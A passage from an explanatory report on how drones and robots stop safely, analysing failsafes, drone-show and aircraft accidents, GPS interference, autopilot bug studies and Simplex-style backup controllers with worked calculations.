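A real drone transfers less energy than it carries in a collision, because its arms bend or break and it may strike a glancing blow. A drone carrying 105 joules could therefore pass a test with a much lower threshold. The European rule also lets a drone meet this requirement by weighing less than 900 grams, so the 0.7-kilogram drone qualifies without an impact test.

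The danger of cutting a drone's motors depends greatly on its size. A 32-gram Crazyflie falling from 30 metres would hit the ground with only about 9 joules, even ignoring drag. That is below the strictest of these thresholds, so cutting its motors is a reasonable last resort almost anywhere. Cutting a heavier drone's motors is safe only if nobody is underneath, which is why NASA's Safeguard depends on keeping the drone over empty ground.

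### Robots that fall when they lose power

Power cuts are also dangerous for robots that have to balance. Engineers have studied this problem most closely in humanoids, so the evidence here comes from them. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints and switch off, but a humanoid that does the same may topple, because its joints must keep adjusting to hold its weight above its feet.

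A walking robot has to take another step to come to rest. In a simple model that puts all the robot's mass at one point, at height *z*, a robot moving at speed *v* has to place its foot

x = v√(z/g)

ahead of that point. Roboticists call this position the capture point. If the mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and the robot walks at 1 metre per second, the foot has to land 0.3 metres ahead. A robot with locked joints cannot take that step. If its toes reach only 0.1 metres ahead of its centre of mass, it will fall forwards at any speed above about 0.33 metres per second.

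*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. Standing, a robot of that size has about 530 joules of potential energy if its centre of mass is halfway up, two and a half times as much as the drone at 30 metres. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

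The study group found that nearly all existing robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright by itself. Many of them require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid may have to swing its arms or take an extra step to stop without falling, and either movement could hit somebody. The group therefore wants standards to specify how a robot should behave while stopping, as well as the state it should reach.

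The reliability of such a stop is also hard to express as a number. Engineers usually rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, which suits a relay or a switch. But a humanoid can fall even if every part works, because whether it regains its balance depends on its posture, its speed, the floor and how hard something pushed it. Prather and Keller argue that success rates in defined tests would be more informative, but there are no standard tests of balance as a safety function.

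As an illustration, they suggest that when somebody enters a zone around a robot, it could stand still in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The zone's radius could be the robot's height, adjusted for its motion. For the average humanoid, that means at least 1.63 metres, about twice the distance that the companion robot in the earlier example needed for passive safety. The robot could hardly work in a narrow hallway with somebody else present, and it could not fall away from people on both sides.

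ISO, the international standards body, has circulated a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including robots with legs and robots that balance on wheels. The draft excludes household robots and refers their makers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. According to Prather and Keller, ISO 13482 relies on stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not cover self-balancing. A self-balancing companion robot could therefore meet the general requirement in ISO 13482 without a suitable test of what happens when it stops.

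This gap matters less for very small companion robots. A one-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 10 centimetres above the floor releases about 1 joule when it falls over. It might break or fall off a table, but it would rarely hurt a person.

### Keeping the power on

Agility Robotics changed the emergency stop on its humanoid robot, Digit. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit has a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that the robot keeps its power until it can stop gently without falling over.

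Keeping the power on during a stop makes an ordinary stop safer, but the stop then depends on the motors, the battery and the balance software. If the balance software caused the emergency, keeping the power on may make matters worse. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, works whatever the software does, but the robot may fall. The choice depends on which faults are most likely and whether somebody is standing within reach.

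In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5, which can kneel, move out of the way or stand still when a person comes near, depending on how it detects them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) calls a humanoid designed to work close to people a milestone for the industry.

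If kneeling halves the height of the robot's centre of mass, it also halves the energy of a fall, so the robot can then lose power with less risk. But the robot must detect a person early enough to finish kneeling, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds. A promotional video can show that the manoeuvre works, but not how often the robot detects people too late or kneels unnecessarily.

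Digit 5's system would also be hard to copy on a low-resource robot, because it uses several vision sensors and a dedicated Nvidia chip to look for people continuously. A cheaper approach is to make falls less harmful with soft padding or airbags, both of which Prather and Keller mention. Researchers have also trained robots to fall more gently, which is a learned safeguard rather than a fixed one.

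### Stopping in the wrong place

A robot that stays upright and stops as designed can still create a hazard if it is in somebody's way. In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship delivery robot waiting on a kerb ramp had left her stuck in the road. There may have been a good reason for the robot to stay out of the road, but waiting on the ramp blocked her way out of traffic. A rule against waiting on ramps would have fixed that problem, if the robot's map showed the ramps.

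Stopping a robot halfway through an action can also create risks, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes of industrial robots in *Physical AI Safety*. A companion robot carrying a hot drink, for example, might be safer if it put the cup down before stopping. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve an exit for each action and then, at random moments during testing, withdraw the robot's permission to act. The same test would suit small robots, since a designer who triggers the stop only when the robot is driving along an empty floor will miss the cases where stopping is dangerous.

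Moving after a stop can be worse than staying put. The clearest example involves a car, because no small-robot accident has had a comparable investigation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then began pulling over to the side of the road, its scripted response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash, concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

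Pulling over is often sensible, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash. But here it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not establish that. A robot arm that has trapped someone's hand presents the same choice between moving and staying still. After hitting someone, a robot needs some evidence that moving again will not injure them. If it cannot get that evidence, the better default is usually to stay still and call for help.

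### Stops that people switch off

Even a harmless false trigger can lead to an accident later if it annoys people enough to disable the stop. The best figures come from factories and cars, as there seem to be no comparable surveys of drone pilots or owners of companion robots. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, reported that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. It attributed roughly a quarter of accidents at machines to this.

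Drivers are more selective about which automatic safeguards they switch off. In 2018, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, published a study of cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Front crash prevention was switched on in 93% of the cars that had it, while lane-keeping systems were on in only 51% of the cars that had them. Lane systems intervene or give warnings far more often in ordinary driving, which probably explains much of the difference. The result suggests that people will tolerate an automatic safeguard if it rarely interrupts them.

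A slightly less sensitive stop may therefore protect more people. Suppose one version prevents 90% of a certain injury when it is on, but a third of owners turn it off, so it prevents 60% of the injuries across all owners. If a second version prevents 80% when it is on and only 5% of owners turn it off, it prevents 76% across all owners. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system followed this reasoning when they ranked staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding collisions.

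Large fleets make the problem worse. Agility wants its safeguards to work across many robots, as Koetsier reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026). If each of 500 robots knelt needlessly once in 1,000 hours of work, staff would have to deal with a kneeling robot every two hours on average, which would give them a strong reason to look for a way around the safeguard.

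The controls determine how much damage an annoyed owner can do. On the Create 3, an owner can lift only the limit on how far the robot reverses and keep the cliff protection, but another value of the same software setting disables the other safeguards too. A better design would also restore a relaxed limit automatically after a short time. It would record each bypass so that the maker could see which stops people dislike and fix the false triggers that annoy them.

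### Matching the response to the evidence

Drone makers can reduce the cost of false triggers by trying a mild response first. PX4's ladder of failsafes, from a warning to flight termination, works this way. The expected-harm test explains why. If *P* is the probability that the hazard is real, given what the sensors show, then a response is worth making when *P* × *B* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *C*. This rearranges to

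P > C/(B + C)

A response that does little harm when mistaken needs little evidence. The table uses invented values for *C* and assumes each response would prevent 90 units of harm, although in practice a mild response often prevents less.

| Response | What must still work | Harm if mistaken | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Position sensors, motors, battery | 0.1 | 0.1% |
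| Land | Motors, height sensor, clear ground | 1 | 1.1% |
| Open a parachute | Parachute, enough height | 3 | 3.2% |
| Cut the motors | The cut-off itself | 10 | 10% |

A drone needs more working equipment for the milder responses, so it cannot always use them. It can hold its position while it checks a doubtful reading, but not if its position sensors have failed or its battery is nearly empty. Whether it can land safely depends on the surface below. In 2023, most of the drones in a light show over Melbourne's Docklands came down in the harbour.

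A parachute still works after the motors fail, but only if the drone is high enough. Suppose it takes 1.5 seconds to open and then lowers the 0.7-kilogram drone at 5 metres per second. The drone hits the ground with about 9 joules of energy, below the strictest threshold above. However, it falls 11 metres before the parachute opens, so a failure at 10 metres ends in an impact of up to 69 joules. After a failure at 30 metres, the drone spends nearly 4 seconds under the parachute, long enough for a wind of 4 metres per second to carry it 15 metres sideways, perhaps into a road.

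Amazon's MK30 also has a graded response, called a "safe contingent landing". FLYING reports that bad weather, obstacles, other aircraft or multiple system failures can trigger it. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear place to land. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a garden in Waco, Texas. It made a safe contingent landing, and no one was hurt.

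The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 flight at a test range. Amazon had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30 to test its contingent landing. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30. The accident illustrates that a graded landing, unlike a simple power cut, depends on the drone's ability to find clear ground.

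A false landing signal can bypass all these steps. Aurora's team had already chosen a cautious response, automatic landing, when the software cut the motors. Amazon's drones were in normal flight and went straight to the most severe response, cutting the motors. The landing detector therefore needs stages as well. PX4's detector goes through two intermediate states, "ground contact" and "maybe landed", before it treats the drone as landed.

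A useful intermediate step is to reduce the thrust slightly and measure the effect. An accelerometer registers the force that holds the drone up. On the ground, the reading stays at 1 g when the propellers slow down, because the ground carries more of the weight. If a hovering drone reduces its thrust by 20%, the reading falls to 0.8 g and the drone begins to sink. After half a second it has dropped about 25 centimetres, and the software can restore the thrust. Practically every drone already has an accelerometer, so this test needs no extra sensor. Averaging the readings over the half second would also remove most of the effect of a rapid vibration like the one that brought down Aurora's aircraft.

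## Which accidents do stops and fixed limits fail to prevent?

A robot with working stops and sensible limits can still hurt somebody, because each safeguard covers only some causes of accidents and people can set it up wrongly. Most of the evidence comes from drones, because government agencies investigate serious drone crashes and publish their findings, while there are no equivalent investigations for companion robots.

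### A boundary in the wrong place

On 21 December 2024, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest during a Christmas light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. His parents said his injuries required open-heart surgery, according to Fox News (2025).

The operator, Sky Elements, was flying about 500 drones weighing roughly a kilogram each. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones would not accept their launch data shortly before the show. The crew worked on the wireless network, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. Everything else showed green, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose in uneven layers, and some collided and fell as they moved into their first picture. In a video of the show, one drone flies fast towards the audience.

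Two more errors appeared in the operator's logs. The whole show was 7° out of alignment, which brought the geofence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres, presumably its distance from the flight paths, instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

Rotating a show by an angle θ moves a point at distance *r* from the centre by 2*r* sin(θ/2), or about 12% of *r* for a 7° rotation. At that angle, a corner of the fence 50 metres from the centre would move 6.1 metres, and one 100 metres away would move 12.2 metres. On a large show, the rotation could matter more than the extra 4 metres from the wrong setting.

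Geofence software compares the drone's position with whatever boundary it has, so it needs a second source of information to detect this kind of mistake. For example, the crew could enter the edge of the audience area separately, and the software could keep the motors off if the fence came too close to that edge. A similar check could have caught the missing file. NASA's Safeguard blocks take-off until it has evidence that the drone is within its limits, whereas the Orlando system showed green without the final flight paths.

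A correct fence might not have protected the boy. The drone had apparently lost control after a collision, and it could have travelled several metres further even with its motors cut. At only 8.3 metres per second, a drone of this weight has 34 joules of kinetic energy, the most that US rules allow a Category 3 drone to transfer to a person.

The pilot did not stop the show after the collisions. Pausing it and recovering the drones would have taken several steps, and he judged it safest to let the remaining drones finish. They landed without further incident. The FAA later suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show. Sky Elements proposed more time on site, extra training and a check by a senior pilot before each launch. The NTSB does not appear to have published a final report, so its findings may change.

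### A limit that nothing enforces

The Damoda Newton V2.2, a 725-gram drone for light shows, has a published wind limit of 8 metres per second. On 14 July 2023, 500 of them took off at Melbourne's Docklands and met winds of up to 18.5 metres per second. 427 of the drones ended up in the harbour. No one was injured.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the accident, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the control software estimated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, and displayed it in a corner of the screen. The estimate reached the limit about ten seconds after the launch command, but the software gave no alert. Neither pilot knew the display existed. It had come with a new version of the software, and the operator had given no formal training on that version. The crew had measured the wind only at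 ground level, most recently 13 minutes before launch, when it was 7 metres per second.

The force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a wind of 18.5 metres per second pushes about 5.3 times as hard as one of 8. A drone resists by tilting into the wind, which leaves less of its thrust to hold it up. Some drones tilted by as much as 53°. At that angle only 60% of the thrust acts upwards, so a drone needs about 1.7 times its normal hovering thrust to hold its height. The drones sank because their motors were already at full power.

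The software had six error codes:

| Code | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| EKF | Autopilot failure | Pilot orders a return to launch |
| W | Waypoint problem | Pilot orders a return to launch |
| B | Low battery | Drone returns automatically |
| F | Outside the geofence | Drone returns automatically, and its motors stop if it stays outside |
| T | More than 0.8 m from its planned position | Pilot monitors it |
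| S | Also away from its planned position | Pilot monitors it |

The most useful early warning was in the least urgent category. Fifteen seconds after the first takeoffs, 45 drones had errors, and within the next 30 seconds another 78 were out of position. The swarm then automatically began to move out over the harbour, and the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds.

Monitoring is a sensible response when one drone strays by a metre, but dozens straying together suggests a shared cause. If each drone independently had a 1% chance of being out of position, a swarm of 500 would have about 5 out of position, and hardly ever more than 15. A rule that kept the swarm over the launch site whenever the count exceeded 15 would need only a counter. At Docklands, this rule would have been triggered before the drones reached the strongest wind.

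Once the drones were over the harbour, none of the failsafes suited the situation. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, but the first command failed because he had not selected any drones. He sent it again five seconds later, and the drones received it. But holding position requires enough thrust to resist the wind, which most of the drones lacked, so they sank while still in that mode.

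Ordering the whole swarm to return would probably have caused many collisions. The drones had no sensors to detect one another and flew as little as 1.5 metres apart, so they relied on each drone following its timed path. A return order replaces those paths with direct routes to the launch site. A swarm of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, or 45 pairs for 10 drones and 124,750 for 500. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding on the way back, 10 drones would almost certainly return safely, but 500 would have about 12 collisions on average.

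Distance and water protected the public, though with less margin than the rules required. The pilot had raised the show to 126 metres, above the permitted 120, to clear a boat's mast, and the software let him launch it. The exclusion zone was 47 to 54 metres wide instead of at least 70, and the ATSB calculated that a wind of 16 metres per second required a zone of more than 100 metres. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence.

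The ATSB concluded that the missing alert increased the risk, but it could not determine whether an alert would have worked, so it did not call the omission a cause of the accident. It recommended that Damoda add one, and the company was considering this, according to the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025). An alert would still rely on a busy pilot to respond. The pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch repositioning the show, the harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The last checklist item was about the pilot's confidence, and he answered "terrified". Such pressures would not affect an automatic block on leaving the launch site, provided the crew could not easily switch it off.

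### A stop that does not act

Sometimes a drone doesn't respond when its operator tries to stop it. The best-documented case involves a 95-kilogram racing prototype. It was far heavier than a small robot, but its kill switch used simple parts like those hobbyists use.

Alauda, an Australian company, was demonstrating the aircraft to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in England on 4 July 2019. The pilot lost control about 65 seconds after take-off. A colleague typed the kill command into a laptop, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hitting anyone.

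The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, identifies three weaknesses in the design:

- The relay stayed closed unless the kill switch opened it, so a kill switch with a broken wire or a flat battery left the power on.
- The kill switch sent no signal back to the ground. If it failed after the pre-flight test, nobody would know until they needed it.
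- When the aircraft lost its control link, it levelled itself and kept its last throttle setting. If it had been climbing, it continued to climb.

The AAIB concluded that an automatic stop that cut the power as soon as the control link failed would have been safer here. It also preferred a relay that would cut the power if the kill switch failed. Either change would make unnecessary crashes more likely, but the AAIB considered this acceptable over an empty display area.

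That reasoning depends on the aircraft's speed. Flying at a height of 20 metres and the permitted speed of 11 metres per second, it would have travelled 22 metres after a power cut, within the 45-metre buffer around the display area. But nothing on board enforced the speed limit, and the pilot flew at up to 25 metres per second. At that speed, the aircraft would have travelled 50 metres, even with an instant response.

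The AAIB could not establish why control was lost, partly because the aircraft had no flight recorder. The kill switch had passed its test before take-off. Investigators found its relay and a power lead loose in the wreckage, and the switch worked again once they reattached both. They could not tell whether the parts had come loose in flight or on impact.

A shared cause seems more likely than two unrelated failures on the same flight. Both circuits were in the same box, which had been through a hard landing in another aircraft the day before. Alauda moved the box to the second aircraft without inspecting the circuit boards.

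A continuous radio signal, called a heartbeat, would have revealed a dead kill switch. The ground station sends a short message several times a second, and the aircraft cuts its power if the messages stop for longer than a set time. A broken radio link then triggers the stop instead of disabling it, but the aircraft also cuts its power unnecessarily more often.

A stop can also depend on the part that is failing. *RouthSearch* (2025) describes such a bug in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot like PX4. ArduPilot's Brake mode is meant to stop the drone as quickly as possible by giving the motor controller a target speed of zero. If someone has chosen bad settings for that controller, the drone never reaches zero and circles endlessly. A similar bug affects the return to launch. The autopilot starts the descent only when the drone is close to its landing point, and an unstable drone may never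 get close enough. A time limit on each step could trigger another response, but a drone this unstable may have no good response left.

### When the drone's position is wrong

A geofence is only as reliable as the drone's position data, which usually come from navigation satellites. The satellites' signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so someone with a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make the receiver calculate a false position (spoofing).

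In May 2026, 89 drones fell during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) reports that the operator, Skymagic, blamed an unexpected change in radio conditions after take-off. The drones' positions became unreliable, and some began failsafe landings. Skymagic said that no drone had left the safety boundary, but a witness described drones smashing onto a wharf and one falling within metres of people. The company saw no early sign of foul play, so jamming may not have been the cause. In a similar accident in Hong Kong in October 2018, 46 drones fell into the harbour during a show, and the organisers blamed jamming.

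A drone can usually detect that it has lost its satellite signal, but it may have no good response. If it descends without knowing its position, it drifts with the wind. A descent from 30 metres at 1 metre per second takes 30 seconds. During that descent, a wind of 4 metres per second could carry the drone up to 120 metres sideways, which is farther than any of the exclusion zones at Docklands.

Spoofing is more dangerous because the drone may not detect it. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to make a hovering helicopter drone descend. The same method could take a drone through a geofence. If a false signal makes a hovering drone appear to drift east at half a metre per second, the autopilot corrects by flying west at the same speed. After 54 seconds, the drone has moved 27 metres, but its calculated position has not changed.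 The whole margin at the stadium where NASA tested Safeguard was 27 metres.

Motion sensors can reveal a sudden jump in position but not such a slow drift. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.02 metres per second squared, about 0.2% of gravity, the position is wrong by 29 metres after 54 seconds, which is at least as far as the spoofed drift. A downward-facing camera would do better because it could detect the ground moving beneath the drone, at least in good light and over a surface with enough detail.

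Investigators sometimes have evidence that the drone lacked, such as security camera footage. The ATSB ruled out spoofing at Docklands because the positions on the pilot's screen matched those in the footage.

### Failsafes that conflict

A failsafe that is safe at one moment can be dangerous a few seconds later, or when a second fault occurs. Researchers look for these cases in simulators, where crashes do no damage.

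Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, made simulated sensors fail while ArduPilot and PX4 were flying. Seven sensors can fail in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, and the software reads them at least 1,000 times a second, so there are more than 100,000 possible tests for each second of flight. The team concentrated on mode changes, such as the start of a landing, because programmers often write a fault response with only one mode in mind.

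This method found 165 unsafe scenarios, compared with 5 found by choosing failures at random for the same length of time. Taylor and colleagues traced the scenarios to ten previously unknown bugs, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4. They report that five of the bugs led to a crash, three to the drone flying away and two to a failed take-off.

One of the ArduPilot bugs turned a normal landing into a crash. If the motion sensors failed when the drone was less than 2 metres above the ground, the failsafe made it fly home using GPS. Flying home this way is reasonable at normal heights, but GPS altitude is too imprecise near the ground. Finishing the landing would have been safer. The landing lasted less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem.

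To test their method, the team also put five known bugs back into the software, and the method found all five. With one of these bugs, PX4 could handle either a low battery or a lost position, but when both happened together, the battery failsafe made the drone fly away.

A drone often has more than one layer of failsafes. An operator's mission software may respond to a lost signal after 20 seconds, for example, while the autopilot beneath it waits 60, and a human pilot can intervene at any time. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested how these layers interact. In one set of simulations, the pilot tried to take over during take-off. The results depended on timing, with 20 flights for each range of delays:

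| Delay before the pilot intervened | Flights with a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05–1 second | 100% |
| 1–5 seconds | 65% |
| 5–10 seconds | 0% |

A tester who always waited ten seconds would have concluded that the handover worked. The team also checked its simulation findings on physical drones.

*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. The team used language models to search both autopilots for logic errors. One AI agent proposed flaws, another wrote and ran simulator tests, and a third examined the flight logs. Of 428 proposed flaws, 235 needed hardware that the simulator could not represent. The agents tested the other 193 and reported 147. After two experts removed false alarms and duplicates, 105 previously unknown flaws remained.

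| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Commands with invalid or mishandled values | 57 |
| Parts of the software working from different information | 29 |
| Departures from the communication standard | 11 |
| Safeguards not enforced | 8 |

The last row understates the problem for fixed limits, because some flaws in the other rows also disable safeguards. The first row includes a flaw that allows a circular geofence to have a negative radius, which can make the fence useless. The second includes a timing error in PX4 that can keep a drone flying to its next waypoint after an order to pause. The drone still switches to its holding mode, so a pilot who checks only the mode would think it had stopped.

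Liang and colleagues also found that PX4 does not reliably recheck a mission when the operator adds a no-fly zone. PX4 checks the route when the operator uploads it, but if a new zone later covers part of that route, the drone can fly into the zone. An operator might add such a zone because a rescue helicopter has arrived.

These figures don't show how often such bugs make drones crash, since some bugs may occur only in very unusual circumstances. The increase from 10 to 105 doesn't mean that the autopilots became worse, because the teams looked for different kinds of error. The newer count is probably too low, because the agent that examined the logs missed 6 of 25 genuine problems in a separate test, so some of the 46 proposals it rejected may have been real. Researchers can examine ArduPilot and PX4 this closely because the code is public, and autopilots with secret code may have just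 as many flaws.

Wrong limits are also an old problem. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues of 569 autopilot bugs, which listed incorrect limits on settings as one of eight types of bug.

### Hazards that are on no list

Some accidents happen even when every limit is correct and every stop works, because nobody wrote a rule for the hazard that caused them. Companion robots could plausibly have such accidents.

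A robot that stops in a dark hallway has reached its safe state, but somebody may trip over it. For an elderly person, such a fall could be much worse than a slow collision with the robot.

A limit on motor strength can fail to prevent pinching injuries. Suppose a robot's arm joint is limited to a torque of 1 newton-metre. The force is the torque divided by the distance from the hinge, so the arm pushes with 10 newtons at 10 centimetres but 100 newtons at 1 centimetre. A limit that makes the hand harmless may therefore still allow the joint to crush a child's finger. Preventing this usually takes a cover or a wider gap, which no software rule can replace.

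Distress is even harder to list. A robot that suddenly goes limp and silent may frighten a child or a person with dementia, even if the stop was correct. A rule against upsetting people would not help much, because a cheap robot has no sensor that reliably detects distress.

A fixed rule covers only hazards that somebody foresaw and could express in terms the robot can measure. Homes and public places contain an open-ended variety of people, objects and activities, and owners add to it when they give instructions in ordinary language. Some harmful situations will therefore match no rule, however many rules there are. Adding rules also creates new ways for them to conflict. Engineers would have to test 45 pairs of failsafes if there were ten, and 190 pairs if there were twenty.

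The accident reports support this argument. Alauda's safety assessment listed 22 hazards, including collisions with other remotely piloted aircraft, although no others were flying. It did not consider that the aircraft might fly away or that the kill switch might fail. At Docklands, the operator's risk assessment included drones falling into the water, but most of its precautions concerned batteries and inspections. A separate plan covered wind, which eventually caused the drones to fall, but the crew did not use it.

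Defenders of fixed limits can reply that a limit can reduce the harm from an accident even if nobody foresaw the cause. A low speed cap makes a collision gentler whether the cause is a software bug, a slippery floor or a running child. Keeping people away from a drone show works in the same way. At Docklands, 427 drones came down in a closed harbour without injuring anyone, while in Orlando roughly 50 came down and one seriously injured a child. Distance from the crowd was probably not the only difference between the two shows.

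Hazard analysis applies this idea systematically. Engineers start with an outcome, such as a drone leaving its area, and work backwards to its possible causes. Chambers and colleagues used a tree of hazards to decide what to test and found failures that the drone's developers had missed. They said their tree was not exhaustive. The method makes omissions less likely but cannot prove that there are none.

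Makers can estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a maker has logged 200 incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 6%. The estimate assumes that owners report incidents of every kind and that the robots and their surroundings stay much the same. It is probably too low for distress, which people may not think to report.

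For the remaining hazards, a robot needs a cautious default response for when no specific rule applies. This works best if the robot has a response that is nearly always safe. A vacuum can stop, so an incomplete list of rules does little harm. Missing rules are a much more serious problem for a drone, which has no such response in the air. Companion robots on wheels are closer to vacuums. One that stops in a dark hallway could also switch on a light, which would help prevent a fall whatever had made it stop.

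## Do verified backup controllers and safety filters do better than a plain stop?

A plain stop interrupts the robot's task, and some robots have no safe way to stop. Engineers have developed two other safeguards. A backup controller takes over from the main controller and steers the robot back to safety. A safety filter changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. Both are forms of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller while the robot is working.

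Lui Sha described the backup design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to analyse. The monitor switches control of the motors between them. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, writes that the design combines the safety of the backup controller with the features of the main one.

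Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. A fast program that may contain bugs sorts a list, and a checker examines the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but proven program sorts the list again. A robot cannot undo a collision, so its monitor has to check each command before the robot carries it out.

### When the backup takes over

The main controller may act only while the backup can still recover. Let *R* be the set of states, such as combinations of position and speed, from which the backup can bring the robot to safety without breaking a limit on the way. In each control cycle, the monitor predicts the state the robot would reach under the main controller's next command. If that state is in *R*, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

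This rule keeps the robot safe if it starts in *R*. Every command the monitor accepts leaves the robot in *R*, so the backup can still recover the robot when the monitor rejects a command.

A plain stop is the special case in which the backup is "halt". *R* then contains every state in which the robot has enough room to brake. The companion robot in the earlier examples moves at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.125 metres to brake. Suppose its monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and braking begins at once. At 0.20 metres from a wall, the robot can continue for another cycle because it will still have 0.15 metres left. At 0.15 metres, the monitor halts it because another cycle would leave only 0.10 metres. The robot comes to rest 0.025 metres from the wall. A fixed distance threshold is a coarser version of this rule that ignores the robot's speed. NASA's Safeguard also fits the design, with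 a power cut as its backup.

Nesti and colleagues tested a different backup on a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. Halting the motor would let the pendulum fall, just as cutting the power would topple a humanoid. The main controller was a neural network, and the backup was a standard balancing controller. The team approximated *R* as the set of states *x* for which

xᵀPx < 1

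where *x* lists two angles and their rates of change, and *P* is a 4-by-4 matrix that the team calculated in advance. Working out xᵀPx takes about 20 multiplications. It took the monitor less than 0.4 microseconds, while a round trip to the neural network took up to 4 milliseconds. When somebody pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control and the backup restored the balance. The network regained control only after xᵀPx had fallen below 0.1, which prevented the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

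Almost any robot could do the monitor's calculations, but estimating *R* is harder. If the estimate is too large, the backup may take over too late to recover, and if it is too small, the backup interrupts the main controller unnecessarily. Nesti and colleagues also simplified the check by using the pendulum's current state instead of its predicted one. They saw no problems as a result, but the argument for the rule depends on the predicted state.

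### Simplex on two rovers

Nesti and colleagues also used Simplex on a small four-wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor. A neural network steered it using three laser distance measurements. The backup was essentially a plain stop preceded by two speed limits. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it.

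When the team threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop began within one 100-millisecond laser cycle. In another test, a simulated attack doubled the network's top speed to 2 metres per second. The speed limits took effect several times, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without coming to a full stop. The team kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many false triggers in a corridor only 2 metres wide.

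In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave the backup a harder job, which was to steer a wheeled robot back to its planned path while it kept moving. The robot, a prototype for parcel deliveries, had to stay within 1 metre of the path. Recovery is harder on a sharp bend, so the team calculated a separate *R* for each range of curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor uses only the regions that match the path ahead, which lets the main controller keep control for longer.

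In the final test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot, a method called behaviour cloning. On three runs over an urban course, the backup intervened about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. However, three successful runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63% per run at the 95% confidence level, and the team reported no runs without the backup for comparison.

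In an earlier, more informative series of tests, the team repeatedly made the main controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table adds up the results for three circular courses and three arrangements of backup controllers.

| Monitor's look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Farthest from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
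| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

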